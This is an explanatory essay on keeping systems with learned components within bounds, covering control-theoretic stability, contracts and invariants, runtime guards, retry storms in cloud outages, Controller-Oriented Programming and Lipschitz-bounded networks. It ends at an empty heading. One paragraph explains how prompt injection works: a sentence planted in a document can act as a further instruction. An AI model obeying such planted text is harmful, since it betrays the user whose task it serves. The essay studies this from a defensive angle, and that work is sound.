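# Stability-aware programming: how far software design can keep AI-driven systems within bounds

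## What it means for a learned component to stay within bounds

An AI-driven system is ordinary software built around at least one learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer's instructions. In a car with driver assistance, conventional code reads the sensors, keeps time and operates the brakes, while a neural network picks out the other vehicles in the camera image. In *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, a survey of 248 studies, Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021) trace the difference between such systems and older software to the learned component, whose rules come from the training data. Because nobody writes those rules as program code, an engineer who wants to know what the network will do with a new image can't look up the relevant line and mostly has to run the network to find out.

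"Stability-aware programming" most naturally means designing software so that a system with a learned component stays within stated limits. The term is not established and has no literature of its own, but relevant work comes from control theory, programming languages, the verification of neural networks and the security of language-model agents (programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email). These fields share many terms but don't always define them the same way.

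### Three meanings of "stability"

In control theory, the mathematics of regulating machines and processes, stability describes how a system responds to disturbances. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a boat, which has to right itself after a gust of wind instead of tipping over. A system is stable if a limit on the size of the disturbance implies a limit on how far the system strays. A stronger version also requires the deviation to die out once the disturbance stops. Stability matters most in a closed loop, where a system's outputs change its own later inputs, because an error can return as input and grow. For simple loops, engineers can determine stability on paper with tools such as transfer functions.

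Machine learning researchers often mean instead that a small change in the input makes only a small change in the output, a property usually called robustness. It can be stated as a Lipschitz bound, which is a number L such that |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L·|x − y| for all inputs x and y. This property describes a single function and involves no loop or passage of time.

Software testers also call a program stable when it behaves the same way from run to run, though "repeatability" is a clearer word for that. In *The Impact of Environment Configurations on the Stability of AI-Enabled Systems*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and colleagues (2024) study a closely related property, whether a system behaves the same way when the surrounding configuration varies.

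Ouyang, MaungMaung and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of ChatGPT-based Sentiment Analysis in AI Quality Assurance*, group robustness and repeatability together. They built a small program that used ChatGPT to label product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. Identical questions sent at the same moment from two devices got different replies, and they report that answers varied even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. They ran the same set-up in June and December 2023 and found the December version worse at recognising neutral reviews. That result may be unreliable, because under 3 per cent of the 983 Amazon reviews in the test set they describe, or about 26, are neutral. In the robustness tests, the model handled most of their altered texts but had trouble when they replaced words with synonyms. These tests don't address the control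 engineer's question of whether a feedback loop containing ChatGPT would ever settle down.

### A thermostat that holds the wrong temperature

Suppose a thermostat is set to 20°C, but its sensor reads three degrees low. Every minute the controller compares the reading with the setting and warms or cools the room by half the gap (ignoring heat loss through the walls). The room settles at 23°C, where the sensor reads 20. If someone opens a window and the temperature drops to 19, the sensor reads 16, the gap is 4, and the controller adds 2 degrees. The room warms to 21, then 22, then 22.5, and so on back to 23.

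This thermostat is stable in every sense above, but it is permanently off by three degrees. Disturbances die out, a small change in the reading changes the heating by half as much, and the same readings always produce the same commands.

Whether the thermostat is safe depends on the limit. If the room must never exceed 30°C, the thermostat is safe but incorrect. If the room stores medicines that spoil above 22°C, the same steady behaviour is unsafe. Switching the heating off in January would satisfy both rules but be useless. If the controller corrected by two and a half times the gap instead of half of it, an error of 1 degree would become 1.5 degrees in the opposite direction, then 2.25 degrees in the original direction, and the swings would keep growing. The loop would be unstable even though the controller was still repeatable and its output still had a Lipschitz bound (L = 2.5).

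### Specifications, contracts and invariants

A system is correct only relative to a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, against which someone can check it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish this from the *requirement*, which describes the change people want in the world. For the thermostat, the requirement is a room at 20°C and the specification is a sensor reading of 20. The code meets its specification, but meeting the requirement also depends on the assumption that the sensor is accurate, which is false here. Bloomfield and Rushby say that such assumptions about the environment are often the hardest and most error-prone part of the whole engineering effort.

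Programmers often break a specification for written code into contracts, one for each routine. A precondition must hold when the routine starts, and the routine then guarantees that the postcondition holds when it finishes. An invariant is a statement that holds at the start and that every step preserves, so it holds throughout.

A purchasing program with a spending cap shows how invariants, preconditions and postconditions fit together. The invariant is *spent ≤ cap*. The routine that makes a payment has the precondition *price ≤ cap − spent*, and its postcondition is that *spent* has gone up by exactly *price*. Together, these conditions ensure that the new total is still at most the cap. The invariant holds at the start, when nothing has been spent, and every payment preserves it, so it holds after any number of payments. The argument covers purchases that no tester tried. It doesn't depend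 on how the program chooses what to buy, so a language model could make the choice.

"Never exceed the spending cap" is a safety property, and "eventually buy the ticket" is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider (1985) formalized this distinction in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states, and a property as the set of acceptable sequences. A property P is a safety property if every execution outside P has some finite beginning with no continuation in P. Once a program has exceeded the cap, it has violated the property whatever it does later. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation in P. A program that has not bought the ticket yet may still buy it later, so no finite record can show a violation.

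They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it. S may include some executions that are not in P, so let L be the set of all executions except those. Then L is a liveness property, and the executions in both S and L are exactly the ones in P. For example, "buy the ticket without exceeding the cap" is the intersection of the safety property "never exceed the cap" and the liveness property "eventually buy the ticket".

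A program that does nothing satisfies many safety properties, including the spending cap, so a proof of safety alone may be of little use to the user. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "buy the ticket within an hour" is violated if the hour ends without a purchase, and the program can use a clock to detect this.

The technical sense of "safety" includes some properties that have nothing to do with harm and excludes some that do. Alpern and Schneider give first-come-first-served service as an example of a safety property, though serving a queue out of order need not harm anyone. "The fire alarm eventually sounds" is a liveness property, even though people could die if it never sounds.

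### Testing, proof and runtime enforcement

A method for checking a system against a specification is *sound* if it never passes an unsafe system when the method's assumptions hold. It is *complete* if it passes every safe system. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. When engineers can't have both, they usually keep soundness and accept false alarms. The assumptions matter because a sound method would pass the thermostat's code.

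Any guarantee also depends on trusted code, the part of the system that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. In the purchasing program, this includes the comparison with the cap, the stored total, and whatever stops the rest of the program from paying by another route, but not the part that picks the purchases. Bloomfield and Rushby describe this separation as normal practice in critical systems, where engineers keep the parts that need the most assurance small and simple and shield them from everything else.

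Testing is the most familiar way to gain confidence in a system, but it takes too long for demanding targets. Catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft should be so rare that none occurs in the whole life of a fleet, a rate Bloomfield and Rushby put at about one failure in a billion hours. If a system has run for n hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, it has about an even chance of running another n hours without failing. Supporting the aircraft figure by testing alone would therefore take around a billion hours, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running in parallel, it would take more than a century.

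Aircraft can still be certified because engineers analyse the design as well as testing it. If that analysis makes them 95 per cent confident that the system contains no faults, then after n hours without failure they can expect about 10n more. Ten thousand hours of testing can then cover the hundred thousand hours that a new system might run in its first year, and experience from that year supports the next. This tenfold gain depends on understanding the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider unachievable for learned components. Test results also predict future behaviour only if the system stays the same, and *Shifting paradigms in verification and validation of AI-enabled systems* points out that a system which goes on learning is designed to change.

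Proof, by contrast, covers every case that the assumptions allow, including those nobody thought of, as in the argument about the spending cap. But someone must write down the specification and the assumptions in full, then carry the reasoning through all of the code. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, write that for neural networks with large numbers of parameters this is "not a practical reality".

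Runtime enforcement checks each state or proposed action against the specification while the program runs, and blocks or replaces whatever would violate it. This doesn't require predicting what the component will do, so the component can be opaque. But the check must come before the damage, an acceptable alternative must be available, and violations of the specification must be detectable from a finite record, which rules out pure liveness properties.

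### Why contracts fit learned components badly

The contract for a sorting routine is that, given any list of numbers, it returns the same numbers in ascending order. For a pedestrian detector, the precondition would be something like "the input is a road scene of the kind we trained on", and the postcondition "the output marks every pedestrian". A program can't evaluate either of these from a definition. Checking the postcondition would itself require a pedestrian detector, and networks are trained for this task because hand-written detectors aren't good enough.

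General-purpose language models lack even an informal contract. Ouyang and colleagues note that ChatGPT has no clear functional requirements, which software quality work normally starts from, so they limited their study to one narrow task. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say that correctness is hard to specify and check for office-type tasks such as correspondence and research, and they summarise the usual standard as "I know it when I see it".

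Even with a usable contract, it is harder to check that a learned component meets it than to check written code. A programmer can verify a long routine piece by piece, because each loop has an invariant and each call has its own contract. The steps inside a trained network are only arithmetic, and nobody assigned them a purpose, so there is no obvious place to attach an intermediate claim.

Language models also remove the separation between instructions and data that older contracts relied on. *Computer Architecture Today*, a blog on computer hardware research, gives the example of the "execute bit", a hardware feature that blocks many attacks by keeping a processor from running data as code. A prompt has no equivalent. The instruction "summarise this document" and the document reach the model as one stretch of text, so a sentence planted in the document can act as a further instruction,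 which is called prompt injection. A programmer can ordinarily guarantee that a written routine will treat its second argument only as data, but can't guarantee this for a language model simply by declaring it.

Designers can often still specify a partial contract on a learned component's output. *Managing the Stochastic* (Thompson, 2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, bases an architecture for code generation on this idea. Each step has a precondition, a language model that generates a candidate, and a guard, which is ordinary code that checks the candidate, for instance by parsing it or running tests on it. If the guard rejects the candidate, the workflow does not advance, the error message goes into the next prompt, and the model tries again, up to a fixed limit. On three programming tasks with 13 small models, success rates rose by up to 66 percentage points, using 1.2 to 2.1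 times as much compute.

That figure is the best case, since it covers only models that had first qualified as able to follow instructions, and it comes from only three tasks. The design's safety property is that no candidate that fails its guard ever enters the workflow, however bad the model is. Whether the workflow reaches its goal does depend on the model, and if the attempts run out, the program reports failure. Passing the guard means only passing its tests, so a program that is wrong in a way the tests miss will enter the workflow even when the architecture works as intended.

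### Safety in the model or safety in the system

Thompson's design places no trust in the model and relies entirely on limits around it. The alternative is to keep the model itself within bounds by training it, fine-tuning it and examining the result. Bloomfield and Rushby call reliance on the surrounding system the "dependability" perspective and reliance on the model the "trustworthiness" perspective, and they firmly favor dependability.

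The main argument for their side is that nobody understands the inside of a learned component well enough to justify claiming a low failure rate, and testing can't make up the difference, so the justification has to come from parts that people do understand. Winther and Fredriksen give the example of a car in which a learned component can handle adaptive cruise control because collision avoidance is a separate function that radar or lidar and a few written rules can perform. If the network behaves oddly, the collision system brakes, so the unreliable cruise control annoys the passengers but doesn't cause an accident.

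In "AI safety is not a model property" (*AI Snake Oil*, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a separate argument from context, which concerns misuse more than malfunction. Their example is a phishing email, which is an ordinary message with a deadline and a link. The harm lies in the linked page, which the model never receives. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so the defence belongs in mail scanners and lists of blocked addresses.

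The case for working on the model starts from the weaknesses of guards. Winther and Fredriksen concede that a monitor discards any output it can't recognise as acceptable, including outputs better than anything a conventional program would produce, so the monitor limits how well the system can perform. Their car example is also rather convenient, since the cable they propose under the road surface for lane keeping would work only on roads that have one. In open traffic a guard has to identify other road users, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that this is difficult without machine learning, so the guard ends up with a learned component of its own. The problem is worse for a general assistant, where the rest of the system may be little more than a wrapper around the language model and no written rule can separate good answers from bad ones.

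Narayanan and Kapoor also allow exceptions to the claim in their title. Some outputs, most clearly AI-generated child sexual abuse material, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and it makes sense for the model to refuse to produce them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that the right place for a safety measure varies from case to case and that blanket statements in either direction don't help. This seems right, and it is close to what *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* proposes for far more capable systems, which is to train the model to be aligned and add monitoring and access control to limit the harm if the training failed. Bloomfield and Rushby go much further in their 2025 paper and call for an end to attempts to align models. Their evidence doesn't justify this, because it shows only that training can't provide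 a strong guarantee alone, and training could still make the guards' work much easier.

Their earlier report frames the choice more usefully. Engineers justify a critical system with an assurance case, a structured set of claims with evidence for each, and they can decide how much *credit* to take for the learned component's good behaviour. They don't need to take any in the purchasing program, because the cap holds whatever the model proposes. If a guard relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians, they are taking some credit for that network, and they need an argument for how often it will miss one.

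## Programming feedback loops so that their stability can be analysed

Software can go out of bounds even when each of its parts meets its specification. The best-known case is the retry storm. A program that gets no reply from a server within a set time (the timeout) usually sends its request again. This helps if the network lost the first request, but if the server is just slow, the repeat adds to its work, so it falls further behind and more requests time out and are resent.

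### Components that recover alone but not together

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated server that can answer 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step and repeat any request that has waited four steps, so the server normally has room for five more per step. If a surge leaves more than 20 old requests unanswered, clients repeat each one every four steps, which adds more than five requests per step and takes the total above 35. If the surge lasts long enough, the backlog keeps growing after new traffic has returned to 30 requests per step, and the server wastes much of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered.

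A metastable failure is bad behaviour that sustains itself after the original shock has passed. In one example, it arises between a server and its clients, though neither is faulty alone. The server clears its queue whenever fewer than 35 requests arrive per step, and the clients' list of unanswered requests shrinks whenever replies outnumber new requests. But neither can recover until the other does. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that such a failure requires a cycle of components in which each can push the next away from its good state, or hold it away. A designer who finds no such cycle can rule the failure out, as far as the model fits the real system. A cycle doesn't make the failure inevitable, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components do their work.

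A retry storm can also occur in a queue that is stable according to textbook queueing theory. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a server that handles 10 requests per second on average and receives 9.5, with a nine-second timeout and up to three retries. The queue would drain after any surge if there were no retries, but with them a 200-second spike fills it to about 100 requests, which take the server ten seconds to process. New requests therefore time out before the server reaches them, and at four attempts each, the load can rise from 9.5 requests per second to 38. In the simulation, the queue was still full ten minutes after the spike ended.

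### The AWS and Azure outages

Lee, LiBretto and colleagues argue that failures in large cloud systems often look like stability problems, in which each component works correctly but the feedback loop connecting them is unstable. Their slides, *Analyzing Code Stability Using Control Theoretic Techniques*, present research funded by the US defence agency DARPA and cite two outages. The companies' own accounts of those outages only partly fit this explanation.

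The first failure hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 7 December 2021. According to AWS (2021), an automated change to one service's capacity made many clients on an internal network open connections at once, which overwhelmed the devices linking that network to the main one. The resulting delays caused more connection attempts and retries, which kept the devices congested for nearly seven hours. The clients should have spaced out their retries, but a hidden defect stopped them from doing so adequately.

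The second outage, in November 2018, stopped users of Microsoft's Azure cloud from signing in with multi-factor authentication. According to the slides, an overloaded cache (a fast temporary store) replied slowly, causing timeouts and a cascade of failures that lasted 17 hours. Tech Monitor reported the same cause and duration from Microsoft's early account, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Reveals Causes of Global MFA Outage* gives the duration as 14 hours. Microsoft's final analysis, quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *What Happens When MFA Fails?* (2018), found three separate defects. The first slowed communication with the cache under heavy traffic, which made the second more likely to restart the front-end servers. The restarts added more delay and triggered the third, which exhausted the back-end servers while the monitoring system still showed them as healthy. Delay and restarts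 formed a loop here too, but fixing the defects would have prevented the outage without any stability analysis.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025) describes an outage in a system that must regularly renew its "leases" on many physical servers. An addressing fault cut the system off from its database, and many leases expired. When engineers repaired the fault at 2:25 a.m., the system began to renew them, but there were so many that renewals timed out before they finished, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. The system made no progress until engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 and began restarting machines. It had recovered all the leases by 5:28, three hours after the fault was repaired.

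### Timeouts, retry budgets, circuit breakers and rate limits

Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Marc's Blog (2021), regard the feedback loop as the root cause of such failures because many different triggers can start it. The standard remedies weaken the loop in different places.

A timeout stops a client from waiting forever, but it also sets when retries begin, so it has to suit the length of the queue. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server with a capacity of 10 requests per second, a normal load of 5, a five-second timeout and up to five retries. The simulation raised the load to 15 requests per second for ten minutes before returning it to normal. The service recovered when the queue had room for 35 requests, but stayed stuck for the remaining half hour of the simulation when it had room for 150. A full queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds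 to clear, so the server can still reply in time, but a full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, three times the timeout.

Exponential backoff makes a client wait longer before each attempt, for example one second, then two, then four. In the simulation by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, this eliminates the failure. A retry budget caps retries at a set share of new requests. With a budget of 10 per cent, total traffic in their example could not exceed 33 requests per step, which leaves the server enough capacity to clear its backlog. The same budget would be too high for the server that receives 9.5 requests per second, because the total could reach 10.45, above its capacity of 10.

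A circuit breaker cuts off calls to a service after a run of failures. After a pause, it lets a trial request through and resumes calls if that succeeds. A server with a rate limit refuses requests above a set rate. When Alvaro and colleagues cut arrivals from 9.5 to 8 per second after the spike, their simulated server recovered quickly.

These measures all delay or refuse some work that the system might have completed. Isaacs (2026), in *Analysis for Better Resilience*, describes choosing a retry policy as a trade-off between protecting the server and keeping the service available to clients. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to keep retries in a separate queue and serve original requests first, which avoids the delay of backoff.

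The protective code is itself a controller, so it can also destabilise the system. During the 2025 AWS outage, automatic health checks tested machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. The machines alternately failed and passed, so the system kept removing them from service and putting them back. This extra work slowed the health checks and caused the system to withdraw more capacity, until engineers switched off the automatic removal. Testing is a slow way to find such behaviour. Alvaro and colleagues report that a single load test can take a day or more to set up and run.

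### Controller-Oriented Programming

Programmers can instead write the program so that an analyst, or another program, can read the feedback loops from its code. This is one aim of Controller-Oriented Programming, which Jessa Lee and others developed at Apogee Research. SymLang is the first language of this kind.

Its two distinctive constructs are partitions and controllers. A partition groups implementation options that the program may treat as equivalent. In the abstract for the talk, Lee specifies that the options do the same thing but may do it in different ways. A controller chooses among the options while the program runs and manages side effects, so that the rest of the code can run as if its parts were independent.

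This separates a program into two flows. The action flow delivers the required function, and the controller flow restores the preconditions that the action flow needs. In the purchasing program with a spending cap, for instance, making a payment would belong to the action flow, and topping up the account before it runs low would belong to the controller flow. In most programs the topping-up code would be scattered through the purchasing code, so anyone studying the loop would first have to find it.

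Lee also hypothesises that partitions and controllers will make it easier to prove invariants, since a controller exists to maintain one. Her team was working with the research institute SRI to add partitions to Yices, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied. The stability analysis in the slides is a separate method that doesn't depend on that work.

### The DataStore example

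The slides apply the method to a program that receives an endless stream of whole numbers and must report, within a bounded time, whether it has seen a given number before. The program keeps the numbers in many small stores and sorts these into three partitions: *Unused*, *HasCapacity* and *Full*. Each new number goes into a store in *HasCapacity*. When that store has no room left, a controller moves it to *Full*, and if *HasCapacity* is empty, the controller brings in a store from *Unused*. Starting a store takes time, so another controller creates new ones in advance.

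Lee and colleagues ask whether the number of unused stores could grow without limit. They test for bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stability, which requires every bounded input to produce a bounded output. The input is r, the rate at which inserts use up stores, and the output is h, the number of unused stores.

The controller estimates how many stores the program will need during one start-up period, which is T times a smoothed value of r. It compares this target with h and adds stores at a rate equal to the gap. Inserts meanwhile remove stores at rate r, so

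rate of change of h = (target − h) − r.

Engineers draw such relations as a block diagram, with a box for each operation and arrows for the signals. They then apply the Laplace transform, which turns differential equations into algebra. Differentiation becomes multiplication by a variable s, and the smoothed target becomes T·r/(s + 1). The equation is now s·h = T·r/(s + 1) − h − r, and solving for the ratio of output to input gives the transfer function:

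h/r = (T − (1 + s)) / (s + 1)²

The values of s that make the denominator zero are the poles, and they show how the system behaves after a disturbance. A pole at p adds a term to the response that varies as e^(pt), which dies out if the real part of p is negative and grows if it is positive. A linear system of this kind is BIBO stable exactly when all its poles have negative real parts, so a pole with a real part of zero rules out BIBO stability. Lee and colleagues wrongly give an ideal oscillator as an example of BIBO stability. A bounded input at the oscillator's natural frequency makes its output grow without limit, as when someone pushes a frictionless swing in time with its own rhythm.

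The DataStore's only pole is at s = −1, so the program is stable. If it acquired 100 surplus stores, about 37 would remain after one unit of time and 14 after two.

The team also analysed two real bugs that junior developers had introduced. In the first, the code computed the gap as *setpoint + size* instead of *setpoint − size*, so the more stores there were, the more the code created. This changes the denominator to (s + 1)(s − 1), which has a pole at +1. A surplus of 100 stores would grow to about 272 after one unit of time and 739 after two.

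The second bug is harder to spot. The controller counted only the stores that were ready for use and left out those still starting up, so it kept ordering stores that were already on their way. In the algebra, a delay of T appears as e^(−sT), and the poles now include the solutions of s + e^(−sT) = 0. For small T these all have negative real parts, and the program works. The threshold is T = π/2, or about 1.57 time units. There s = i is a solution, because i + e^(−iπ/2) = i − i = 0, and the number of stores oscillates without growing or fading. Above the threshold the swings keep getting larger. (The slides also list a pole at 0, which would make the program unstable for every T, but the numerator is zero there as well and cancels it.)

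A developer who tested the second version on a fast cloud service would probably find nothing wrong. But the program doesn't control the start-up time, and an outage that lengthened it could push the system past the threshold. Compilers don't catch either bug, since both versions are valid code with the right types. The transfer function covers every value of T at once.

A stable program can still have too few stores. For a steady rate r, the transfer function of the correct version gives a long-run value of h = r(T − 1). If T is 0.5 and r is 10, h is −5, which would mean a shortage in a real program. Lee and colleagues list as future work an analysis of whether enough stores are available.

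The method is also hard to apply to the retry storms that motivate it. Transfer functions describe linear systems, in which doubling the input doubles the output. A retry loop isn't linear, because retries start only when waiting times pass the timeout. A linear model of normal operation could therefore have all its poles in the stable region and still omit the stuck state.

The analysis was at an early stage. The team first derived the block diagram by hand, then built a prototype that derives it from the code, using data and control flow and the known Laplace transforms for standard controllers. The prototype handles only programs that use a restricted set of basic operations. The slides report analysing only one program, the DataStore, though the team believed the tool would extend to others.

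### Loops that contain a learned component

The prototype works because programmers build controllers from operations whose Laplace transforms are known. A trained network doesn't come with a transfer function. An engineer can approximate the network by a linear function near one operating point, but can learn little from that approximation about how the network responds to other inputs.

The small-gain theorem requires much less information. A component's gain is the largest factor by which it can scale a signal, so a component with a gain of 0.8 turns an input of size 10 into an output of size 8 at most. A loop of two stable components is stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

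Suppose the two components in a loop have gains of 0.8 and 1.1, with a product of 0.88. A disturbance of size d enters the first component along with the signal returning round the loop. If x is the size of that component's total input, then x is at most d + 0.88x, so x can't exceed d/0.12, or about 8.3 times the disturbance. If the second gain is 1.5, the product is 1.2 and the inequality becomes x ≤ d + 1.2x. Any positive x satisfies this, so the inequality puts no upper limit on x, though the loop may still be stable.

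The DataStore's controller feeds an accumulator, which has infinite gain because a constant input makes its total grow forever. The theorem therefore can't certify the correct program. It also can't distinguish that program from the version with the wrong sign, because changing a signal's sign doesn't change its size. A delay doesn't change the size either, so latency can't destabilise a loop that passes the test. The theorem suits learned components, because a bound on the gain may be all an engineer knows about them. Designers can build some networks to have such a bound.

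It isn't clear how to define the gain of a language model, meaning the largest ratio of output change to input change, because text has no natural size. Counting edits works poorly, since deleting "not" from "do not delete the backups" is a tiny edit that reverses the instruction. Measuring distance by meaning requires another learned model. The output can also jump from one action to another as the input changes, and the ratio then has no upper limit. When a model gives different replies to the same question, as ChatGPT did for Ouyang and colleagues, the output changes with no change in the input. Experiments can't establish the gain, because the largest ratio observed is only a lower bound on it.

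Some researchers leave the AI model's behaviour out of the analysis and treat its error as an external disturbance. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, takes this approach. As with any disturbance, the stability guarantee holds only if the error is bounded.

Ordinary code can sometimes enforce that bound. Suppose the thermostat in the earlier example has an accurate sensor, and a language model adds its own adjustment each minute, which a written rule clips to 1 degree in either direction. Each minute, the controller halves the gap and the model adds at most 1 degree. A gap of 10 degrees becomes at most 6, then 4, then 3, and this upper bound approaches 2 degrees whatever adjustments the model makes. The method requires outputs that can be scaled down, so it doesn't work for a command to delete a file.

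More ambitious analyses still depend on numbers that are hard to obtain. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) derives conditions under which an agent in a feedback loop is stable, but notes that its bounds may be hard to verify when the agent relies on a language model. The conditions are also conservative, so stable systems may fail them, and they don't cover an agent that misreads its input.

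### Proposals to treat AI software as a dynamical system

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) applies the language of control to software agents. The harness is the code around the language model that assembles its prompts and feeds the results of its actions back to it. The paper describes the harness as the controller and argues that an agent's response to errors depends on the harness and doesn't improve when the model does. This claim is too strong, because a better model may respond to a failed action recorded in its prompt by trying something else, and in any loop the result depends on both the controller and what it controls. The paper also defines stability as expected progress towards the goal never decreasing, which differs from BIBO stability. An agent that makes no progress and spends more on every attempt would satisfy that definition.

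In *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) look for definitions that would cover AI systems in general. They point out that recent work on causality calls a model stable if it still works when the distribution of its data shifts, whereas control engineers use the term differently. Most learned components have been fixed mappings from input to output, but newer designs keep an internal state or plan ahead, so they need both meanings of stability. The researchers propose separate classes for static, non-stationary and dynamic systems, with general definitions of stability, robustness and sensitivity. The paper is conceptual and leaves application to particular systems for later. Clarifying the terms is useful, but an engineer would still need a bound on a particular component's behaviour before claiming that any loop is stable.

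Salama, Bahsoon and Buyya (2019), in *Architectural Stability Reasoning using Self-Awareness Principles*, offer experimental evidence for a looser property. They study cloud software that reconfigures itself while running, and call it stable if its quality of service stays within set tolerances or returns there after a disturbance. Their system chooses each adjustment by learning from the results of earlier ones. They tested it in a simulated cloud, with traffic that followed the pattern of the 1998 football World Cup, and report that it kept behaviour stable. A simulation with one traffic pattern can support such a claim about performance, but it can't establish a bound for every possible input.

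The self-published essays on "Stability Engineering" offer less. The Stability Engineering Institute's *Stable-Worthiness* proposes that autonomous systems earn a certificate, as aircraft do, before they connect to shared infrastructure. Stress tests that add delays and strengthen the coupling between systems would establish the limits within which each system behaves reliably. These are reasonable things to test, but the essay defines its central property only in words and reports no measurements. Its sample certificate lists a "Gain Class" of G6 without explaining what it measures or how to determine it.

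## Building limits into the model itself

An engineer can bound a network's behaviour by choosing an architecture that can't exceed the bound, whatever weights training produces. Some of these architectures limit how much a small change in the input can change the output. Others confine the output to an allowed set, such as payments within a budget or text that parses as valid code.

### Networks with a Lipschitz bound

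The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number L such that an input change of size d changes the output by at most L·d. The small-gain theorem requires this kind of limit.

A network applies its layers in sequence, so its constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Suppose a network has two layers, with constants 2 and 3. An input change of 0.1 becomes at most 0.2 after the first layer and at most 0.6 after the second, so the network's constant is at most 6. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, its constant is the matrix's largest singular value, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. Most activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between layers, have a constant of at most 1, so they don't increase the product.

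*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains how such a bound, L, produces a guarantee for a classifier, which gives every class a score and picks the highest. If the top score leads the next by a margin m, no input change of size up to m/(√2·L) can alter the choice. The formula includes √2 because one score can fall while the other rises. This limit, called the certified radius, can be computed with a single run of the network. If the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.3 and L is 6, the radius is 0.7/(1.41 × 6), or about 0.08.

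The product bound is often far too high. Suppose the first layer doubles the first of two numbers and shrinks the second to a tenth, while the second layer shrinks the first number to a tenth and triples the second. The layers' constants are 2 and 3, but together they multiply the two numbers by only 0.2 and 0.3. The true constant is 0.3, a twentieth of the bound, and the certified radius for the same scores could have been 1.65. The product would be exact only if the direction that the first layer stretches most were also the one that the second layer stretches most. (Bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through a trained network, can give tighter limits near a particular input.)

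Dividing each layer's weights by their largest singular value brings the product down to 1, but it doesn't make the bound tighter. The example network would then have a true constant of 0.05 and would barely respond to its input. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect an input without changing its length. All their singular values are 1, so a chain of orthogonal layers has a constant of exactly 1.

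Ordinary training doesn't keep weights orthogonal. Adding a penalty for departures from orthogonality brings them close to orthogonal but doesn't guarantee a strict bound. A stricter method trains a set of unrestricted numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into an orthogonal matrix, so the bound holds whatever values training produces. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead moves the weights only along the set of orthogonal matrices. It approximates each step to save time, and resets the weights to the nearest orthogonal matrix after every pass through the training data. The *Orthogonium* (2026) library gives programmers ready-made orthogonal layers.

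### What a certified radius is worth

The usual measure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at a chosen radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, a two-billion-parameter network by Hu and colleagues classified 57.0 per cent of images correctly and certified 41.2 per cent at a radius of 36/255. When they trained a network of the same size for a radius of 1, the figures fell to 41.0 and 22.4 per cent, so the stronger guarantee lowered ordinary accuracy by 16 points.

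Even these radii are small. The distance combines the changes to every colour value, so brightening each value in a 32-by-32-pixel image by one step on a scale of 255 moves the image by about 55/255. Nobody would see the difference, yet it exceeds the smaller radius. A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable. If the network confidently mistakes a pedestrian for a signpost, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on every nearby image.

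The guarantee also depends on trusted code. The theorem applies to exact real numbers, but computers round them. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who formally verified a program that issues such certificates and found exploitable flaws in an earlier one. In one demonstration, a model was certified on 98.42 per cent of a set of handwritten digits, but more than 1.58 per cent of the images had adversarial examples within the radius, so some certificates were false. A common method for estimating the largest singular value is another weakness, because it approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, L is too small and the certified radius is too large.

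Language models mostly fall outside these methods because they rely on attention layers, which multiply parts of the input by one another. Such multiplication has no Lipschitz constant. For example, squaring a number turns a change from 10 to 10.1 into a change of about 2, but a change from 1,000 to 1,000.1 into one of about 200. Researchers have built modified attention layers that do have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, the attention-based design behind language models, with certificates as large as those of convolutional image networks.

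### Monotone networks

Sometimes a designer knows the direction of the right response but not its size. A thermostat, for example, should never heat less because the room has become colder. If all of a network's weights are zero or positive and its activation functions never decrease, raising an input can never lower the output. Training can then set the weights to any values that are zero or positive without breaking this rule.

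This restricts what the network can learn. With ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the output can only rise at a steady or increasing rate, so it can't represent heating that levels off at the boiler's maximum. A Lipschitz bound can avoid this restriction. If f has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then f(x) + x never falls as x rises, because raising x by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum and lowers f(x) by at most 0.1.

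Monotonicity does not limit how strong the response is. The thermostat that corrects by two and a half times the gap is monotone, but its temperature swings grow without limit.

### Projecting an output onto the allowed set

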